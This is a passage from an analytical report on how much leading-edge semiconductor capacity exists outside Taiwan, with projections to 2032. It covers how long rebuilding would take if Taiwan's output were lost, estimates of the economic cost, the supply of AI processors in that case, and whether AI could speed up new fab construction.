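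The US industry's trade association co-wrote the forecast and used it to argue for extending government support, so it had a reason to show that subsidies worked. The 28% figure is still plausible, because TSMC's larger plans may make up for Intel's delays. TrendForce's forecast that Taiwan will still have about 55% of advanced foundry capacity in 2030 is consistent with that figure, although it counts chips up to 16 nanometres as advanced.

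### An earlier projection that AI overtook

The projections in Hunt's 2022 brief can be checked against what has happened since. He argued that $23 billion of government incentives could give the US enough capacity to meet all its own demand for leading-edge logic through about 2027. The money would support four fabs, each making 35,000 wafers a month. Two would start making 3-nanometre chips in 2023, and the other two 2-nanometre chips in 2025.

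He estimated world demand at 250,000 wafers a month in 2021 and assumed it would grow by 5% a year. He counted a quarter of that demand as American, which came to 76,000 wafers a month in 2025. Because a customer can't easily switch a design from one chipmaker to another, he recommended one fab for Intel, one for Samsung and two for TSMC.

The companies built in the US, but mostly later than Hunt expected. Intel began 18A production in 2025, but TSMC's 3-nanometre production in Arizona and Samsung's Texas fab are not due to start until 2027. Hunt had expected 3-nanometre production in the US to start in 2023.

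On Hunt's assumptions, US demand would reach about 84,000 wafers a month in 2027. Intel makes about 30,000 a month on 18A. If TSMC's second Arizona fab and Samsung's Texas fab each reached 10,000 by the end of that year, the US would have about 60% of the capacity it needed. The projection would therefore probably be wrong even without the AI boom.

AI has also made Hunt's measure of demand out of date. He divided American demand between the chipmakers by counting phones, tablets, computers, games consoles and servers, about 265 million devices a year. His figures imply one wafer supplied about 350 devices. A wafer holds at most 88 large AI chips, and some AI processors use two, so each processor needs at least four times as much silicon as his average device.

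Demand has moved towards these large chips. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC expects its sales to grow by 44% in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Higher prices explain part of that growth, so it isn't directly comparable with Hunt's 5% growth in wafers, but the gap is very large.

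Capacity at the newest node is also a weak measure of what customers need, because the 5-nanometre class still brought in 28% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, compared with 33% for 3 nanometres and 8% for 2 nanometres, according to 周. TSMC has sold all the wafers it can make, so its output shows how much it can supply rather than how much customers want. At the December groundbreaking in Arizona, Wei told customers he had no more wafers to share, UA.News reported.

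### A range for the end of 2032

Together, these plans allow a rough projection of output at 3 nanometres and finer. Taiwan starts with 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and about 40,000 at 2 nanometres. The 2-nanometre figure is estimated from TSMC's revenue, assuming that both kinds of wafer sell for the same price. If ten of the 13 plants in development in Taiwan are fabs and each makes 20,000 wafers a month, the island will make about 405,000 wafers a month by the end of 2032.

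The slow case assumes that three TSMC fabs in Arizona are making such chips by then, the middle case assumes five, and the fast case assumes seven, also with 20,000 wafers each. The figures for TSMC's rivals are guesses based on Intel's present output and Samsung's plan for 50,000 wafers a month in Texas.

| Wafers a month | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | 60,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |
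| TSMC in Japan | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Intel and Samsung in the US | 60,000 | 100,000 | 130,000 |
| Rivals elsewhere | 30,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Taiwan | 405,000 | 405,000 | 405,000 |
| Share outside Taiwan | 29% | 40% | 47% |
| US share | 21% | 29% | 35% |

If two of the ten new Taiwanese fabs make 3-nanometre chips, Arizona would have 29% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond in the middle case. That is very close to TSMC's own figure, which suggests that the assumptions are reasonable.

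In the middle case, fabs abroad could make 275,000 wafers a month at these nodes in 2032. That is about two-thirds of Taiwan's capacity that year, and more than the 205,000 Taiwan can make now. TSMC's foreign fabs would account for 115,000 of those wafers, or 22% of the company's total, which is the more useful figure for a customer whose chips only TSMC can make.

Probably 30–45% of leading-edge capacity will be outside Taiwan at the end of 2032, with 20–35% in the US. Reaching the upper half of that range would require TSMC to open its fifth and sixth Arizona fabs roughly on time, and Intel and Samsung to reach good yields and find enough customers. ASML would also have to deliver enough machines, and Taiwan would have to keep allowing TSMC to take each process abroad after a few years.

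The range depends equally on how much capacity TSMC adds in Taiwan. If it added half as much as the middle case assumes, the share abroad would rise from 40% to 47%. If it added twice as much, the share would fall to 31%, even though the foreign fabs would make the same number of chips.

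## What would change if Taiwan's output were suddenly lost?

Planned expansion abroad depends on Taiwan. TSMC lends its foreign fabs experienced engineers, gives them processes that already work, and pays for them with profits earned mostly at home. After a war, blockade or disaster, chipmakers would have to rebuild without much of that help. They would have more money and political support, but BCG's three-year minimum would still almost certainly be too short to replace all of Taiwan's output.

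### What each kind of loss takes away

| | Planned expansion | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | TSMC sends them where it needs them | Most can't leave the island | Some die, some fight and some escape |
| Headquarters research | Continues | Slows or stops | Probably ends |
| Machines in Taiwan | Keep running | Intact but soon idle | Destroyed, sabotaged or out of reach |
| Spare parts | Move freely | Stocks in Taiwan are cut off | Stocks in Taiwan are lost |
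| Packaging in Taiwan | Available | Cut off | Lost |
| TSMC's profits | Pay for new fabs | Mostly stop | Mostly stop |

TSMC's fabs would probably stop in a war even if no missile hit them. Mark Liu, then its chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the fabs need constant contact with foreign suppliers of chemicals, parts and software. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) quotes him and adds other dangers, such as sabotage by either side and employees refusing to work. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, considers it implausible that China could keep captured fabs running without American and allied supplies.

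A blockade would leave the machines in Taiwan's fabs intact. If it ended after a year, those fabs could restart, and new fabs elsewhere might have too few customers. Private companies would therefore hesitate to build unless governments promised to cover their losses.

An earthquake would more likely interrupt production than end it. One in September 1999 cut power to Taiwan's main chipmaking park for six days, and memory prices tripled, according to Varas and colleagues. TSMC would still have its engineers after an earthquake, so repairing its fabs would be much easier than building new ones.

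### Stress-testing the three-year minimum

Varas and colleagues said nothing about how a war would affect the rebuilding. For their minimum rebuilding time to hold, companies would have to build all the fabs at once, get nearly all the machines within two years, and find enough people who know how to run them.

TSMC's Taiwanese fabs make about 1.34 million wafers a month. Replacing that output would take 67 fabs that each make 20,000 wafers a month. About ten such fabs could replace Taiwan's present output at 2 and 3 nanometres.

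| Assumption | What three years would require | How realistic is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel construction | No wait for permits, and building at Taiwan's pace everywhere | Possible for about ten fabs, very unlikely for 67 |
| Machine supply | 77% of ASML's planned EUV output for two years | Possible only if governments take machines from other chipmakers |
| Know-how | About 11,000 experienced staff for the first ten fabs | Very unlikely without people from Taiwan |

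A single fab could meet the deadline. If builders started at once and finished the building in 13 months, as they do in Taiwan, machine installation and a one-year production ramp would bring the total to 31 months. At the usual US pace, the total would be 42 months. Finishing ten buildings in 13 months would take nearly 160,000 workers, but many electricians and pipefitters would be available because data centres would have few new chips to install.

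Machines are a more serious problem. Chipmakers in Taiwan would no longer need the EUV machines they have on order, which might be about a third of ASML's output. Governments would have to take the rest of the 77% from Intel, Samsung and the memory makers, even though the world would need those companies' chips more than before.

The assumption about know-how is the weakest. TSMC sent about 1,100 people from Taiwan to start one Arizona fab, and it now has only about 3,500 employees in Arizona. New fabs could copy the N4 process from Arizona, but they would have no working N3 line outside Taiwan to copy until Arizona's second fab starts production in 2027. Each new fab would also take experienced people away from one of the few fabs still producing. Intel and Samsung have their own experts, but their processes are different, and customers would need to redesign their chips to use those processes.

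An all-out effort might open a first group of fabs in about three years. Most would probably copy TSMC's N4 line in Arizona or add capacity for Intel and Samsung. Together they would replace only part of Taiwan's current output.

### Would an emergency make the work faster or slower?

Governments could use emergency powers to remove permit delays and decide who gets scarce machines, although Washington would need the Dutch government's cooperation to redirect machines made by ASML. Governments could also suspend competition law so that TSMC Arizona, Intel and Samsung could share engineers and methods.

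The cost of replacing the foundries would be easy to justify. Varas and colleagues estimated that electronics makers would lose $490 billion of revenue a year, so the $350 billion replacement cost would equal less than nine months of lost revenue.

The closest wartime precedent is synthetic rubber. Japan cut off most of the world's natural rubber in early 1942, and the US raised its synthetic output from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. The government paid for the plants, and rival companies shared their patents and research. But those companies already understood the chemistry, and several firms could build the equipment. Chipmakers would have to rely on one company for EUV machines and on far fewer experts.

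The chip shortage of 2020–23 is a more recent and less encouraging case. Carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 alone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that chipmakers still took more than three years to catch up, although cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older ones. However, this was a commercial effort without emergency powers, and chipmakers had reason to fear that demand would fall again.

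War would also damage the countries that would have to rebuild advanced chipmaking. Bloomberg Economics (2026) assumes that a US–China war would disrupt ports in Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia as well as China. Japan supplies most of the world's photoresist and South Korea most of its high-bandwidth memory. China would probably also stop exporting magnets and critical minerals.

Machine makers need chips too. In Bloomberg's war scenario, the output of machinery makers outside China falls by 65%. If ASML's output fell that much in the first year and then returned to plan, ASML would need about three and a half years, instead of three, to supply 150 EUV machines from half of its output. Governments could avoid much of this delay by giving ASML priority for chips.

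An emergency would speed up construction but slow down almost everything that depends on people or parts from East Asia. Since construction is not the weakest assumption, replacement would probably take longer after a sudden loss than under a well-funded peacetime programme of the same size.

### What would the loss cost?

Estimates of the economic damage range from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $10 trillion, partly because they measure different things.

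Varas and colleagues based their estimate on the share of phones, computers, servers, cars and industrial cameras that use Taiwanese chips. They counted device makers' revenue but not the effects on the rest of the economy. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, gave a higher figure in May 2023 without explaining the calculation, according to Reuters' *Top US spy says Chinese invasion halting Taiwan chip production would be* (2023). Mickle also reports on a confidential 2022 McKinsey study for the Semiconductor Industry Association.

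| Estimate | Loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Varas and colleagues | $490 billion in a year | Revenue of device makers |
| McKinsey, for the US industry | 11% of US output and 16% of China's | Loss of Taiwan's chips |
| Haines | $600 billion to $1 trillion a year for the first few years | World economy, if TSMC stopped production |
| Bloomberg Economics | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, in the first year | War between the US and China |

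Bloomberg explains its method in the most detail. Its economists first estimate the chip shortage. Losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. The economists assume that factories cut production in line with the shortage, because a missing chip can stop a whole product. They then use international input–output tables to trace the effects on suppliers such as metal producers.

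The $10.6 trillion estimate includes the effects of war on trade and financial markets as well as the loss of chips. It assumes that trade between the US and China stops completely and that US allies put 50% tariffs on Chinese goods. To avoid counting the same loss twice, it includes only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry. Bloomberg Economics' *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* had reached almost the same total two years earlier.

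The estimated loss depends heavily on the assumption that production falls in line with chip supply. If every factory that uses chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world output. Stockpiles and substitutes would reduce it. A working paper from the US International Trade Commission, summarised by ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that a major disruption would raise the price of logic chips in the US by 59%. This seems mild beside Bloomberg's figures because a price covers only the chips that people can still buy and captures little of the loss from products that companies could no longer make.

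The 2021 chip shortage cost the US about $240 billion, according to the US Department of Commerce, or roughly 1% of the country's output. Chipmakers were still producing at full speed then, so losing most of the world's advanced chips would do far more harm. A loss of several per cent of world output in the first year seems plausible even without a wider war, though estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a 3% loss from a 10% loss.

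### Which AI chips could the world still make?

Production of AI processors would fall sharply but not to zero. Much would depend on when the loss happened, because the plants that could replace Taiwan's are due to open between 2027 and 2029.

| Source | Process | Main obstacle for AI processors |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | N4 and N5 | Packaging, until 2028 or 2029 |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab | N3, from late 2027 | Getting N3 to work without help from Taiwan |
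| Intel in the US | 18A | Few outside designs and still-improving yields |
| Samsung in South Korea and Texas | 2 nanometres and older | Redesign, yields and war near South Korea |
| SMIC in China | 7-nanometre class | Low efficiency, and sales mostly within China |

Arizona's first fab already makes Blackwell's logic chips. If it can process 20,000 wafers a month, it could supply in one month as many wafers as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Nvidia used in all of 2023, but only if it stopped making chips for Apple and AMD. If Taiwan's output were lost in 2027, packaging would be delayed for most of those wafers. Intel and Samsung have their own packaging methods, but engineers would have to adapt the processors to them.

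AI companies have little spare supply to cover such a loss. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has said that chips, not power, limit the growth of AI data centres. McKinsey's 2022 study found that many large US technology companies had enough chips to last several months.

Processors that are already installed would keep working, so AI services would not stop. Suppose that output had doubled every year before the loss and that each processor lasts five years, the lifetime Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume. With no new supply, the stock would shrink slowly at first, because most of the processors would be young:

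| Years after the loss | Share of processors still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 0% |

Owners would run old processors for longer and repair them with parts from broken ones, and developers would find ways to do more with the same hardware, so a drop to zero in available computing power is unrealistic. The bigger change would be that computing power stopped growing. Companies that had planned to double theirs every year would have to choose between training new models and serving existing customers.

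The loss would also affect competition between the US and China. According to Lawfare, most analysts think the US has a narrow lead in AI that rests largely on Taiwanese chips. The US would probably keep a larger stock of good processors than China, but China would still have the chipmaker SMIC, which doesn't depend on TSMC. Lawfare warns that this could give China a reason to cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips if China feared the US was about to pull far ahead.

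### How a 2023 forecast of chips and war has aged

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative" AI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the chances of overcoming ten obstacles, estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier obstacles had been overcome. For two of these obstacles, slow chip expansion and war, they gave a 46% chance that the world would build enough chip factories and power plants, and a 70% chance that war would not delay AI past 2043.

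Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of chip growth now looks too cautious. They thought Nvidia used about 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023. TSMC now aims to package 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month for all its customers. Packaging wafers and logic wafers aren't directly comparable, because memory takes up part of each packaging wafer, but AI production has clearly grown by tens of times. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only 90% odds that the industry would reach 200,000 AI wafers a year by about 2040, and it has probably passed that level already. Their highest scenarios, with 20 million wafers a year or more, are still far off.

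Other assumptions have held up better. The estimate of three to five years for a new fab matches the time it took in Arizona, and TSMC still makes nearly all advanced AI chips.

The record provides less evidence about war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 75%. They relied partly on a July 2021 forecast by six skilled forecasters, who estimated a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. No such conflict occurred, but that was the likely result anyway, so its absence is weak evidence that the danger was overstated. Bloomberg considers war unlikely soon but thinks the risk is rising. The damage a war would do to AI should shrink over time, since far more chipmaking capacity would exist outside Taiwan in 2032 than in 2027.

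Even if both obstacles were certain to be overcome, their estimate would rise from 0.4% to only about 1.2%, because most of their doubt concerns software, cost and robots.

### Could AI speed up the rebuild?

Some researchers think that advanced AI could make factories much faster to build. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its publisher calls rough, describes a scenario in which AI systems first direct human workers and later control robots that build more robots. It estimates that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run companies and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. Fully automated factories might then double the number of robots in about a year.

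Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar doubling time using a different method. He used US government tables showing what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and companies reinvested everything they made. But he expects the first doubling to take several years, because the world has few suitable robots and machine tools, and electricity supply grows slowly.

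Both arguments assume AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, and robots that barely exist yet. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but production of ordinary robotic arms only every eight years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the wider debate, finds very fast growth plausible but leaves physical bottlenecks as an open question.

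Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more doubtful. They argue that large projects have long delays built in and that the first human-level AI systems would not quickly solve problems that thousands of engineers have worked on for decades. The AI would also need processors, and the loss of Taiwan would stop most of the supply. Governments could still assign existing data centres to the rebuild, so the shortage would limit the effort more than prevent it.

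AI would help most with know-how, the weakest part of the three-year estimate. It could search production data for the causes of defects, adapt chip designs to another company's process, and guide new technicians through repairs. It would be most useful if the records of Taiwan's processes survived, though much of what experienced engineers know may never have been written down.

Some physical steps would still take time:

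- Builders have to finish the cleanroom before machines can go in.
- Zeiss has to polish and test mirrors for each EUV machine, and ASML has to assemble, ship and install it.
- A leading-edge wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, so engineers who change an early step may wait that long to see its effect on a finished chip.

The last delay limits even a very clever AI. In a one-year ramp, engineers can complete only about four consecutive full rounds of trial and correction, though they can run many experiments in parallel and test some steps separately.

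If AI halved the usual US times for construction, installation and ramp-up, and governments waived permits, a fab would take 21 months instead of 42. But supplying the EUV machines for all the fabs would still take three years at half of ASML's planned output. To shorten the whole rebuild, AI would have to speed up work at ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers as well as at the fabs.
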